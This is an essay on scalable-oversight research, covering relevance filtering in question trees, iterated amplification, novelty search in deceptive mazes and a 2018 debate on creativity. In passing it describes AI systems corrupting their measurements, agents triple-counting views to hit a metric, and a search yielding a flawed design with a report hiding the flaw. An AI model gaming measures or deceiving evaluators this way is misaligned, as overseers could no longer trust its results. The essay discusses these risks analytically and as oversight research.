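# Goal-relevance filtering in question decomposition and the stepping stones it can exclude

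## Question trees, the relevance rule and accountability

Scalable oversight, a branch of AI safety research, studies how to supervise AI systems on tasks too large or difficult for one person to check. Several of its proposals rely on question decomposition. A worker (a person or a model) with little time and access to only part of the material breaks a hard question into easier ones, other workers answer those, and the first worker combines their answers. Debate, in which two AI systems argue for rival answers before a judge, is a related method.

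Goal-relevance filtering is the practice, usually tacit, of asking only subquestions that visibly help answer the question above them. It keeps the effort low and the work easy to follow. It may also exclude stepping stones, which are results that make a later result reachable, whether or not anyone foresaw the connection.

### An amplification tree

The non-profit research group Ought explains the basic structure with a thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*. It starts with the questions that one person can answer in 15 minutes at a computer, then gives her 100 assistants. These are copies of her with the same ability and the same 15 minutes, but they work so fast that their answers come back at once. Each assistant may have 100 assistants of her own, and so on. This is an amplification tree, and the question at the top, which all the work should help to answer, is the root question.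 Three levels of assistants make 1,010,100 workers and, at 15 minutes each, about 250,000 hours of labour, so it matters a good deal what they work on.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the product of 351 and 5019 as an example of a root question. The top worker opens a workspace that contains only this question. She might ask for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019. Each of these questions goes to a new worker, who sees only that question and may split it again. These workers don't know the root question, and don't need to know it to answer their own. They return only the numbers 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019, which the top worker adds to get 1,761,669.

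Real questions split less neatly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sketches a tree for comparing two designs for a public transit system. People may judge such designs poorly, and data on how they turn out take ten years to arrive. The top worker therefore asks which design is more useful, which costs more in total, and what could go wrong with each. The worker given the cost question asks about construction, maintenance, and how to weigh money spent now against money spent later. The worker on construction looks for comparable projects, estimates what they cost and considers how this one differs. Workers pass short answers back up the tree, and combining them takes value judgements as well as arithmetic.

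### HCH and iterated amplification

HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH") is the idealised form of such a tree. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed it as a way to specify what a person would conclude after practically unlimited reflection. Every worker is a copy of the same human and can consult further copies, who can consult more copies, and so on without end.

In weak HCH, a worker receives a question, returns an answer and is gone. In strong HCH, as Ought describes it, a worker who consults another gets back a pointer to that worker's state along with the answer. She can use the pointer to ask a follow-up question later, and she can also include it in a message to somebody else. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) describes the strong form more loosely, as workers who talk to each other directly and share an external memory. Zhu adds that most people mean the weak form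 when they write "HCH", while Christiano had come to mean the strong one. The difference matters for stepping stones because weak HCH loses whatever a worker learned but left out of her answer. Strong HCH lets somebody who could later use that information go back and ask for it, provided that she holds the pointer and suspects there is something to ask about.

No one could run HCH, and even a modest tree takes a lot of work. Iterated amplification replaces most of the tree with a trained model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M), in the simplest variety, as a human answering a question with access to a model M. M is then repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(M). In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, the human takes a question Q, asks k subquestions, reads the model's answers and writes a final answer A. The system stores the whole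 transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A). A second model learns from the transcripts to stand in for the human. This stand-in answers questions with the main model's help, and the main model learns from the resulting pairs (Q, A). At first the main model answers at random, so it gives the human no useful help. It then learns the answers she can give unaided, then those that need a single split, and so on, always learning from a composite system slightly better than itself. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in the human's place. Each task took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to that program, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. But the program already knew how to split every question, so the tests don't show whether people can split the questions that matter.

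### The relevance rule

Under the relevance rule, a worker may ask a subquestion only if she can say beforehand how its answer would help with the question she was given. This is an idealised reading of how amplification trees work, and the proposals for such trees do not state it in this form. Christiano and colleagues come nearest when they write that the human finds a subquestion "that would help them answer Q", but they are describing what a sensible person does, not requiring her to give reasons or refrain from asking anything. They also allow the decomposition to be quite inefficient, as long as the subanswers help at all. The rule combines helpfulness with a demand for stated reasons, which has a closer precedent in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022). *The spectrum* describes hypothetical systems in which every proposed action comes with an argument for taking it, and a separate evaluator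 can reject the proposal.

The filter can act both when a worker chooses her questions and when she chooses what to report. Ought explicitly instructs workers reporting back to "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." Suppose that in the transit tree, a worker pricing maintenance reads about a comparable city and notices that its buses became punctual in the same year that its schools changed their opening hour. The worker above her wants a maintenance figure, so she returns only that. A worker forecasting rush-hour demand elsewhere in the tree could have used the finding, but in weak HCH it could reach that worker only by passing up through others who had no use for it. Permitting a wider range of questions would not prevent this loss, because the question was already relevant and the tree lost a by-product of answering it.

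There is still a case for the narrow instruction. Ought points out that a worker's task becomes less clear if she can affect computations far away in the tree without going through the worker who consulted her. A stranger with 15 minutes can follow the instruction "help the person who asked" more easily than "report whatever might interest someone", which is too open-ended to follow in that time. A parent with 100 assistants also could not read all the replies that the broader instruction would produce.

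Some subquestions are components, whose answers become part of the answer above them, as the cost of construction becomes part of the total cost. Others are clues, whose answers help in choosing an approach but do not enter the final answer. Zhu's sketch of how to break up a difficult mathematical problem consists largely of clues. The worker asks for possible angles of attack, and whoever receives that question looks at features of the problem and checks whether she has solved anything similar. None of this needs to appear in the proof. Both components and clues satisfy the relevance rule, because the worker can say in advance what she will do with the answer. A question with no visible link to the one above it fails the rule, but only relative to what people know when they ask it, and it can become a component if somebody later finds the link.

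The rule excludes exploratory questions, which a worker asks without a stated use for the answer, but it still allows a good deal of open-ended work. The transit tree includes a search for any risks in either design. The results can't be predicted, but it is clear how any risk found would be used. In one experiment by Christiano and colleagues, the task is to find the shortest path between two points in a graph, and the program that stands in for the human must name the first step. It asks the model for a suggestion, sometimes draws a random neighbour of the starting point as an alternative, and keeps whichever turns out to be closer to the end point. The random draw passes the rule because the program already has a use for it. The comparison works only if "closer" is a fair guide, which it would not be if it were a deceptive objective, a measure of progress that leads a search away from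 the route to the goal.

### Accountability, and why overseers want the rule

Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, gave three conditions for calling a system's written-out reasoning authentic. It must be legible, so that an overseer can read it; complete, so that no important step is left unwritten; and causally responsible for the conclusions, which rules out a system that reaches its answer some other way and then writes a plausible argument for it. Stuhlmüller argued that breaking the work into steps that do not share the larger context helps to enforce the last two conditions. This makes sense because a worker who sees only one question and a few subanswers has little else to reason from besides what she already knows.

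Accountability in question trees consists of these three conditions and a fourth, that an overseer must be able to attribute every piece of work to a question. Ought describes a simple way to do this. Each workspace has a budget. When a worker passes on a subquestion, she states how much of her budget it may use. The answer comes back with a note of how much it used, and the system deducts that amount from her budget. An overseer can follow these notes up the tree to trace any hour of labour to the root question.

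Accountability does not strictly require the relevance rule. An overseer can read a question asked on a whim as easily as any other, and the ledger can record its answer and how much of the budget it used. But the question has no purpose against which she can judge that spending. If a worker spends a tenth of the budget on the habits of eels, she can see the amount, but she cannot tell whether it was too much before the result comes in.

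The rule also doesn't secure accountability by itself. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that training discards the decomposition, and that the trained model may solve the task in a totally different way from the human who split it. Such a model gives a subanswer without the tree used to train it. Any accountability the tree provides therefore covers only the steps that someone carried out in the open.

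Overseers still have good reasons to want the rule, mainly because it helps them decide what to trust when they cannot check results. Ought distinguishes supervising outcomes, which means adjusting a system according to its scores, from supervising process, which means judging whether each step is the right thing to do. Its example of outcome supervision is MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi. MuZero has a part that looks like a model of the world, but because training tunes all the parts together for reward, that part need not represent anything a person would recognise. Its example of process supervision is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and the plan for its deployment. A forecast thirty years ahead has no scores to train on. Where scores do exist, it may be easier for a sufficiently capable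 system to corrupt the measurement than to do the task. Overseers may be able to avoid this failure if they understand the role of each component, and each component is there because of an argument that it will fill that role, as is the case for a subquestion with a stated use.

Zhu describes what can happen when a request is passed down without its purpose. An operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes increasing views, and a second group, which is competent but doesn't understand how views relate to revenue, does this by counting each view three times. None of the agents needs to be malicious for this to happen. If the request had included the reason for wanting more views, the second group could have seen that triple counting wouldn't serve it, and an overseer reading the record could have checked the work against that reason.

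Ought acknowledges that training a system end to end can give better results on almost any single metric. In vision and language, end-to-end systems outperformed structured ones. Ought hopes people will choose process-based systems for high-stakes work if these are good enough to be a realistic option. This makes the stepping-stone objection more serious, because a filter that made question trees markedly worse at hard problems would not only prevent some discoveries but also push people towards end-to-end systems, which nobody can read.

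### Fermat's Last Theorem as a root question

In one case from mathematics, both the stepping stone and the date its use became apparent are on record. Suppose in 1960 somebody gives a tree of competent mathematicians Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Would any worker ask whether elliptic curves are modular?

The visible subquestions of Fermat's Last Theorem were about particular exponents. It is enough to prove the theorem for n = 4, which Fermat did himself, and for every odd prime. Around 1850 Ernst Kummer proved it for all "regular" primes, and whether a prime is regular can be tested by calculation. In 1955 John Selfridge, C. A. Nicol and Harry Vandiver used a computer to prove it for all prime exponents below 4002. A question tree under the relevance rule could have continued this way indefinitely, because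 every subquestion would have been a component of the theorem and every answer would have shown progress. By 1993 the calculations had reached four million, but infinitely many exponents remained.

Here, an elliptic curve is an equation that sets y² equal to a cubic in x, with rational coefficients and no repeated root. For each prime number ℓ, one can count its solutions modulo ℓ and subtract the count from ℓ. The curve is modular if, with finitely many exceptions, the resulting numbers are the coefficients of a modular form, which is a highly symmetric function of a complex variable. At a conference in Japan in 1955, Yutaka Taniyama raised a rough version of the idea that all such curves are modular. Goro Shimura sharpened it over the following decade, and a paper by André Weil in 1967 made it widely known. Their questions did not involve Fermat's equation, and in 1960 someone working on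 that equation had no reason to ask about modularity and would hardly have had the vocabulary to do so.

Gerhard Frey outlined the link in 1984. Suppose that Fermat was wrong, and that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5. Frey considered the elliptic curve

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

The discriminant of Frey's curve, a number computed from the differences between the roots, is 16(abc)²ᵖ. Such a high power seemed too peculiar for a modular curve. Jean-Pierre Serre identified what had to be proved to confirm this suspicion, and Kenneth Ribet proved it in 1986. Ribet showed that if the curve were modular, there would also have to be a cusp form of weight 2 and level 2, which is a very simple type of modular form. No such form exists, so the curve is not modular. A proof that all curves of its kind are modular would therefore show that Frey's curve does not exist and that Fermat was right.

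After Ribet's result in 1986, proving modularity became a component of proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles heard of the result that year and set to work on the semistable elliptic curves, a class that includes Frey's. He announced a proof in June 1993, learned within months that it had a gap, and fixed it with Richard Taylor in September 1994. The papers came out in 1995. Wiles knew throughout that his work was meant to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so a relevance-filtered tree could have included this whole stage. However, the repair came from an approach through Iwasawa theory, another part of number theory, that Wiles had tried and put aside about three years before. A worker who reports only what helps her parent might well have said that this approach did not work and left out the rest.

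The rule would not necessarily have excluded Frey's curve either. Anyone attempting a proof by contradiction might naturally ask what could be built from a counterexample, and could easily state the question's use. Yves Hellegouarch, studying Fermat's equation and elliptic curves around 1970, had already written down curves of this form, without connecting them to modularity. But someone who arrived at the curve by working on Fermat's equation could get no further unless the modularity conjecture already existed, and it existed because people with other questions had formulated it and found evidence for it.

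An unlimited budget removes the difficulty, but not in a useful way. A worker can ask whether a proof of a given length exists and split that question by the proof's first symbol, then its second, and every subquestion will be a component. The objection therefore applies only to trees small enough to run. Zhu uses the same theorem to illustrate what very long reflection might achieve, estimating that a person with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2 billion years. The estimate starts from a person with an IQ of 180 who needs 2,000 years, which Zhu finds feasible because people below that level made most mathematical progress. That is true, but those people were not working under a relevance rule.

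The example is also a poor guide to how much extra work lifting the rule would create, because it was chosen in hindsight. Mathematicians in the 1950s made a great many conjectures, and in 1960 nothing indicated that Taniyama's was the one that Fermat's Last Theorem would need. If a question tree had included it without a stated reason, there would have been just as much reason to include all the others.

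## The deceptive maze: when measured progress misleads

Fermat's Last Theorem is a single case, and nobody can rerun the history of number theory under a different rule about which questions to ask. But researchers can rerun a computer search dozens of times, with and without a reward for getting closer to the goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compared the two using a simulated robot in a maze, and the search without the reward reached the goal more often.

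### The robot and the scores

The robot has six rangefinders, which measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in six directions, and four radar sensors that act as a compass towards the goal. A neural network uses these readings to control how the robot turns and moves. The task is to find a network that steers the robot from start to goal in a fixed time, rather than to plan a path.

The search uses NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a population of 250 networks, tests them in the maze, and produces new ones by altering and combining those that score best. The first networks are small, and NEAT adds neurons and connections as it goes. Each test of a network is called an evaluation, and a run could use up to 250,000 evaluations.

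Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with the same settings under three kinds of score. The first is a conventional fitness measure, f = b − d, where d is the distance from the robot's final position to the goal and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. The second is novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards a robot for finishing where few others have. The third is a random score, used as a control.

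The novelty of a robot's behaviour x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, k.

In the maze, a robot's behaviour is its final position. The μᵢ are the k nearest behaviours among the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were highly novel when they appeared. Lehman and Stanley used the squared straight-line distance for dist and set k to 15.

A small invented case with k = 3 shows how the two scores can rank robots differently. The goal is at (10, 10), behind a wall, and four earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (8, 8), (8, 9) and (9, 8). Robot A stops at (9, 9). The squared distances to its three nearest neighbours are 1, 1 and 2, so ρ = 4/3, or about 1.3. Robot B stops at (2, 6), where the three smallest squared distances are 40, 40 and 45, so ρ = 125/3, or about 41.7. B therefore scores far higher in novelty search, but A scores higher on fitness because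 it is 1.4 units from the goal, while B is 8.9 units away. Once B has stopped there, the novelty score for nearby positions falls. A robot stopping at (2, 7) would have scored 42.3 before B arrived, but scores only 26 afterwards.

### Runs solved on each map

Both maps have dead ends that lead towards the goal. On the medium map, a robot that gets part of the way along a winding route can outscore one stuck in a dead end. On the hard map, the search must first explore areas much farther from the goal. Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each map and counted a run as solved if a robot finished within five units of the goal.

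| Score | Medium map: runs solved | Medium map: average evaluations | Hard map: runs solved | Hard map: average evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | – |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 | – |

The hard-map average covers only the 39 successful runs, and a dash means Lehman and Stanley give no average. In a later comparison, they report four successes for the fitness measure instead of three. With either number, the fitness measure did no better on the hard map than random scores.

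A robot that drives roughly straight at the goal ends up in a dead end close to it and earns a high score. A robot whose network has learned only the first part of the correct route ends up farther away and scores lower. NEAT therefore breeds from the networks that drive into the dead end, and their variants fill the population. To get out, the search would have to keep a network whose score had just dropped. NEAT sorts networks into species and makes similar ones share their reward to limit this kind of crowding, but that was not enough.

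Lehman and Stanley also tried a version of novelty search that described a robot's behaviour only by its distance from the goal and rewarded unusual distances, long or short. It solved the hard map in 11 of 40 runs, more than the search that rewarded short distances. But it treated two robots as identical if they were equally far from the goal, even at opposite ends of the maze, so it could not distinguish the stepping stones from other positions at the same distance.

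The effect also appears outside mazes. In a second experiment, Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, which had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, controllers from novelty search averaged 4.04 metres and those from a search that rewarded distance averaged 2.88. Nearly all early controllers fall over, and rewarding the longest fall does little to encourage the alternating steps that walking needs.

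### From the maze to a question tree

If the result carries over to question trees, visible relevance corresponds to closeness to the goal, and a dead end is a group of questions that are clearly relevant to the root question but never settle it. For example, a tree limited to questions about separate exponents of Fermat's Last Theorem would have missed modularity, the indirect route to the proof.

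The comparison is weaker on foresight. The fitness formula uses only the robot's final position, so it gives a robot on a promising detour the same score as one that is equally far away and lost. A worker under the relevance rule can justify a detour by giving a reason for it. Anyone looking at a plan of the hard maze could say that the robot must first move away from the goal because a wall blocks the direct way. Even without a plan, a worker who has hit a wall can ask whether there is another way round, and the use of that question is obvious. The rule therefore excludes only detours that nobody can yet justify. Such detours exist, as modularity shows, but they are fewer than a literal reading of the maze result would suggest.

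The rule also sets a condition for asking a question, whereas NEAT ranks its candidates. In the maze, a robot loses out to one with a slightly higher score, but a question that helps only a little still satisfies the rule. This difference shrinks when a worker has more admissible questions than assistants. If she has 1,000 questions for 100 assistants and picks the most obviously helpful ones, she is ranking them by visible relevance.

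A more serious problem is that the maze is small. Its walls limit where a robot can stop, so a search that keeps trying new places will soon have tried most of them, including the goal. Lehman and Stanley laid a grid over the hard map and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Even with a four-by-four grid, which allows only 16 behaviours, novelty search solved the maze, in 117,107 evaluations on average. In a separate test, which used exact final positions instead of a grid, they removed two of the outer walls so that robots could wander into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference.

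The supply of possible questions is unlimited, so a worker rewarded for novelty alone can ask about the habits of eels, then of newts, and so on until the budget runs out. Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, tested a task with many more possible solutions than earlier studies had used and found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for fitness. They also examined a more modest use of novelty, keeping a fitness-based search varied. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) likewise reports that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains", and proposes that people guide the search by choosing which candidates to develop.

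Still, novelty search does more than try networks blindly. Doncieux and colleagues, in *Novelty search* (2019), argue that in the long run it behaves like uniform random sampling of behaviours, each of which a great many networks share. Selecting networks by random scores, which ignore what the networks do, solved the hard map only four times. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) reports, from tests that included the hard maze, that novelty search keeps favouring networks whose offspring can reach many different places. Novelty search can also work when there are many possible behaviours. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 points along its path instead of only its final position, performance hardly changed. They suggest this is because NEAT tries simple networks before complicated ones, and simple networks rarely produce erratic paths.

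Novelty search also requires someone to decide what counts as new. Lehman and Stanley chose the robot's final position, which also determines whether it has reached the goal. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (2011) notes that such choices draw on prior knowledge of what affects fitness. Some knowledge of the goal therefore enters novelty search through the description of behaviour. There is no equally obvious way to measure how far apart two questions are.

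Trials in the maze also take little computing time, and success is easy to recognise. If each of the 35,109 evaluations were a question that took a worker 15 minutes, the search would take about 8,800 hours, though a person with a map of the maze could solve it at a glance. A computer can check immediately whether a robot has reached the goal, but someone has to recognise that a fact about elliptic curves bears on Fermat's equation.

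### Splitting the objective instead of abandoning it

In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) kept the goal but split the measure of progress into parts. Their maze robot earned a reward at each moment for the distance it had just moved towards the goal. They divided the maze into 4, 16 or 64 regions and totalled the rewards separately for each region. They also ran a version with a single total for the whole maze, which amounts to the ordinary fitness measure.

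They chose parents with lexicase selection. It puts the objectives in random order, keeps only the candidates that do best on the first, keeps the best of those on the second, and continues until one candidate is left or the objectives run out. It reshuffles the objectives for each new parent.

Suppose one robot gains 6 units in the region where it starts, stops in a dead end and scores 0 in the other three regions. Another loses 4 units in the starting region by going the long way round, then gains 3 in the next region and scores 0 in the remaining two. The totals are 6 and −1, so selection by an ordinary fitness measure always picks the first robot. Lexicase selection instead compares the robots one region at a time, in random order. The two regions where both scored 0 make no difference, so the winner depends on which of the other two comes first. The second robot therefore wins half the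 time, even though the method does not reward novelty.

Boldi and colleagues compared this with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that maintains diversity explicitly. MAP-Elites divides the possible behaviours into cells, here by final position, and keeps the best candidate found in each. Both methods had the same number of evaluations, and the results were averaged over 10 runs. On the deceptive maze, only the single-objective version failed. With 4, 16 and 64 objectives, lexicase selection reached the best possible score, and did so faster than MAP-Elites.

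The second task was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight has to visit all 64 squares exactly once. It is deceptive because a tour that misses one square may look nothing like a complete one. The score is the number of squares visited before the first mistake. Boldi and colleagues split this score by areas of the board; with four objectives, each ranges from 0 to 16. More objectives gave longer tours, and lexicase selection beat MAP-Elites with 16 and 64 objectives.

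Lehman and Stanley concluded that "to achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." Boldi and colleagues reply that one can instead "decompose them and work towards each component, in a potentially random order." Question trees also decompose goals, so if splitting a goal is enough to preserve stepping stones, a tree that asks only for components may need no separate allowance for exploration. A tree resembles their method in one respect, since each worker judges a subquestion by its use to the question directly above, not by its effect on the root question.

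However, the split worked in the maze because the regions covered all of it. Any detour the robot needed passed through some region with its own score, and nobody had to know in advance which one. Splitting Fermat's Last Theorem by exponent produces no component that covers modularity, so a tree would never reward work on it, whatever order it took the exponents in. Lexicase selection also keeps rival candidates at the same time, whereas a worker who has divided up her question usually commits to that division.

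Boldi and colleagues also divided each run into equal stretches of time, with one objective for each. On the deceptive maze, this worked about as well as dividing the space. The choice of split mattered more when the aim was to reach as many parts of the maze as possible. A crude decomposition may therefore be good enough for reaching a known goal, provided that the pieces together leave nothing out.

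### Support and limits from later work

Boldi and colleagues compared their 2023 method with MAP-Elites, not with novelty search itself, and a method that rewards difference has since outperformed MAP-Elites. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author, scores each candidate by its average distance from the k most similar candidates that are fitter than it is. A weak candidate therefore survives if it behaves unlike the fitter ones. On a rebuilt version of Lehman and Stanley's maze, this method found a wider and better range of behaviours than MAP-Elites for every description of the robot's path tested. The 2023 result thus shows that splitting an objective can be enough to escape a deceptive maze, but not that it is better than rewarding difference.

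Lexicase selection may not be essential either. Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025), in *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, compared it with tournament selection, which picks a few candidates at random and keeps the one with the best average score. On problems of fitting formulas to data, tournament selection did about as well once each generation used a fresh 10% of the training cases, and it ran faster. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the changing criteria, although these problems were not deceptive mazes. Shahbandegan (2024), in *On the robustness of lexicase selection to contradictory objectives*, found that lexicase selection cannot optimise maximally conflicting objectives under some settings, though it performs well outside those settings.

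Recent search methods often use novelty alongside the goal. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) includes a version that adds a novelty score to the goal score. *SCOPE* (2026) lets candidates compete on novelty only after they pass a quality test, because novelty alone could preserve candidates that are different but consistently ineffective.

Evidence closer to question trees comes from systems in which language models propose the next step. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built coding agents that rewrite their own code. Their system keeps every working agent in an archive and tends to choose high-scoring agents with few offspring as parents, but it can choose any agent. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of software tasks, up from 20% at the start. Two of its ancestors had scored worse than their parents, so a rule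 that kept only improvements would have ended this line of descent. A version without the archive, which always edited the latest working agent, did worse.

That comparison is weak evidence. The released logs contain one run for each version on each benchmark, according to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026). The test also does not isolate the harm done by following the score, because always editing the latest agent is different from always editing the best one. In the logs, however, each edit started from something specific, such as a task the parent had failed. Every edit therefore had a stated use, as the relevance rule would require, and the archive relaxed only the standard for keeping the results.

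The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 system described in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), rates agents by how well their descendants perform, because its developers found that an agent's benchmark score did not match its potential for further improvement. An overseer of a question tree could likewise judge a question by everything that grew out of it, but only after resources had been spent on asking it.

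It is unclear how much any of these selection rules matters when a language model supplies the candidates. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested two simple alternatives to purpose-built systems for evolving programs. One sampled programs independently and kept the best, and the other showed the model some of its earlier working programs before asking for more. At equal budgets, at least one of the two matched or beat the purpose-built system in every setting.

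A novelty filter did help in one recent test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an AI system proposes ways to train a model to be less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter its users) or to seek power less. In one experiment, a proposal could go ahead only if another model with web search rated it surprising enough. The system could revise and resubmit rejected proposals, and it was still trying to improve the same score. It did better on sycophancy with the filter than without it, and equally well on power seeking. But every proposal still aimed to fix a named fault. The filter favoured unusual means to a stated end, which the relevance rule already allows, and the experiment did not test questions with no stated end.

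## The 2018 dispute over creative insight in amplification

Each of these search methods chooses among candidates by a rule that somebody wrote down, but people who have a good idea often can't say what led them to it. This is a problem for an amplification tree, because a worker can pass on only the parts of her thinking that she can turn into questions.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised the problem in 2018 in the comments on *Prize for probable problems*, where Paul Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that iterated amplification was doomed. Sometimes a person thinks about a problem for hours or years, and then a solution suddenly comes to her. Dai guessed that she has been building and testing ways of looking at the problem, and that these guide a search through possible solutions. She can't observe most of this process, so it is unclear how she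 could divide it among workers. Christiano's announcement had already raised a more general form of this worry, that important parts of cognition might be too big to learn safely from a human but impossible to break up safely.

This complaint differs from the stepping-stone objection, but the relevance rule makes the underlying problem worse. A mathematician may feel that a problem has something to do with continued fractions without knowing why. She has a good question but can't say how the answer would help, so the rule stops her from asking it.

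### Search inside the tree

Christiano replied that workers don't have to inspect their insights, because a tree can search for solutions instead. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results. Christiano argued that if such a system can learn to be creative, an amplified one can too, since the amplification step could contain the whole search. Dai objected that this would be exponentially slow, while reinforcement learning presumably is not.

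Christiano pointed to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that faces the same difficulty. It can't explore every sequence of moves, so it explores a small fraction of them. It then trains a network to imitate the result of that search quickly, with some loss of accuracy, and uses the network to judge the positions where the next search stops, so that search effectively looks further ahead. In iterated amplification, the human and her assistants do the slow search, and the model learns to imitate them. AI companies now use a similar loop to improve their models' reasoning, mainly on problems whose answers a computer can check. A model takes a long time to find an answer and then learns to find such answers faster.

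William Saunders, another commenter, worked through the idea with strings of bits. The task is to find a string s for which F(s, t) = 1, where F is a fixed test and t is an input that changes from problem to problem. There are 2ᵈ strings of length d, so ten bits give 1,024 candidates and forty give more than a trillion. Saunders proposed starting with strings short enough to search completely. A model trained on the results may learn which parts of the search tree to skip. Workers then use that model to search longer strings without checking all 2ᵈ candidates, the next model learns from their results, and so on.

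Dai answered with a case in which the model learns a shortcut that the workers cannot use. Suppose that the first bit of s nearly always equals the parity of t, which is 1 if t contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. A model trained on ten-bit strings learns this and solves ten-bit problems in half the time. A worker, who is a copy of the model, then has to find an eleven-bit string. She asks one assistant for a solution that starts with 0 and another for one that starts with 1. The shortcut predicts the first bit, but each question has already fixed that bit, so each assistant still has 1,024 strings to try. The worker could have dropped one of the two questions if she had known what her shortcut was.

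Saunders suggested that before dividing the search, the worker should ask how likely each branch is to yield a complete solution. The model can learn to answer that question as it learns any other, and the worker can then begin with the likelier branch. Suppose there is exactly one solution, the parity rule holds 95% of the time, and assistants try the strings within a branch in random order. A worker who asks first will try about 564 strings on average, compared with about 1,025 for one who picks a branch at random. Saunders acknowledged that the worst case is still 2,048. If the model could give reliable estimates for every bit, not only the first, two estimates per bit would lead to the solution in 22 questions.

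This answers part of Dai's challenge. A worker can use a skill without describing it, as long as the skill shows up in her answers to a question someone knows to ask. Dai replied that this works only for heuristics of a certain form, and asked what would happen if the model had learned to run some algorithm G on t, which produces a list of guesses for s, and to check those guesses in order. Saunders thought that a few general questions, such as the one about branches, might capture some of G's value, and that the workers need only enough heuristics to keep extending the search. AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, had not learned everything experts know about choosing moves either. A model that could run G on short problems might also learn to run it on long ones, though Saunders noted that simple reinforcement learning was poor at this.

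Saunders was not sure that this solved the problem, and asked for an example of a task that people can do but whose heuristics don't carry over from small cases to large ones. Reversing a cryptographic hash would not count, because people can't do it. Nobody in the thread gave an example.

Dai and Christiano also disagreed about what amplification had to match. Christiano was aiming for safe versions of particular techniques, such as AlphaZero's and model-free reinforcement learning, and accepted that amplification could fail wherever they failed. Dai found this limit hard to apply because a powerful enough agent could learn to run any program, including any other kind of AI, so competing with it might mean competing with every kind of AI. Christiano answered that the target was the learning algorithm, not whatever the trained agent might later decide to do. His reply therefore implies only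 that amplification can be creative if reinforcement learning can. It leaves open whether a tree of people can reproduce what one person does when she has an idea.

### The branch estimate as a relevance filter

Saunders's question is a relevance filter, since it directs effort to the branches that seem most likely to contain the answer. It is a better filter than the fitness measure in Lehman and Stanley's maze because it concerns where a search will end up rather than where it is now. An accurate estimate would rank the robot on the long way round above the one in the dead end. Because the filter only orders the branches, a worker with enough budget will also eventually reach the unlikely one.

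But the model learns its estimates from shorter searches, and if long problems follow a different pattern, it will direct workers to the wrong branches with high confidence. The bit-string problem is also unusually easy to divide, because every string starts with 0 or 1, so the solution must lie in one of two branches. By contrast, a mathematician in 1960 who rated approaches to Fermat's Last Theorem by their chance of producing a proof would have rated modularity close to zero or left it off the list.

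The estimate also leaves out what a worker could learn from one search about others. Solving the problem for a hundred other values of t would not produce any part of the string she wants, but she might notice the parity rule in the results. In Saunders's scheme, this kind of work happens during training, when the system solves a great many short problems whose answers nobody needs. The scheme can therefore include exploration while keeping the filter in the tree. This reduces accountability, because a model that has learned the parity rule may give good estimates without any readable record of why they are good.

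### Generating solutions and evaluating them

If workers can propose solutions without explaining where they came from, someone has to judge the proposals. Dai, Christiano, Saunders and Andreas Stuhlmüller discussed this in an online chat, which Saunders summarised in *Amplification Discussion Notes*. The notes divide a creative task into generating solutions and evaluating them. Christiano suggested that workers could generate candidates by taking a random human example or finding an analogy to one they know. A model trained on ten collected proposals should learn what people might propose in general, not just reproduce those ten.

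A search through enough proposals may find one that fools the evaluator. For example, a tree used to find a bridge design that the evaluator will approve could produce a bad design and a report that hides the flaw. Christiano's concern was malign optimisation, in which the search process selects for a harmful result that the evaluator fails to recognise. Saunders suggested in the prize thread that human creativity usually avoids this because people's habits of thought steer them towards harmless ideas, and because people can consider only so many ideas before they find something acceptable or give up.

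In the chat, Saunders therefore asked whether it would be enough to draw proposals from the range people would produce, or whether evaluation could become secure enough to handle proposals from any source, even brute-force search. Christiano saw no good way to avoid needing secure evaluation. Imitating people makes malign proposals much less likely but does not rule them out, and human creativity may not rule them out either. There also will not always be a safer human source to imitate.

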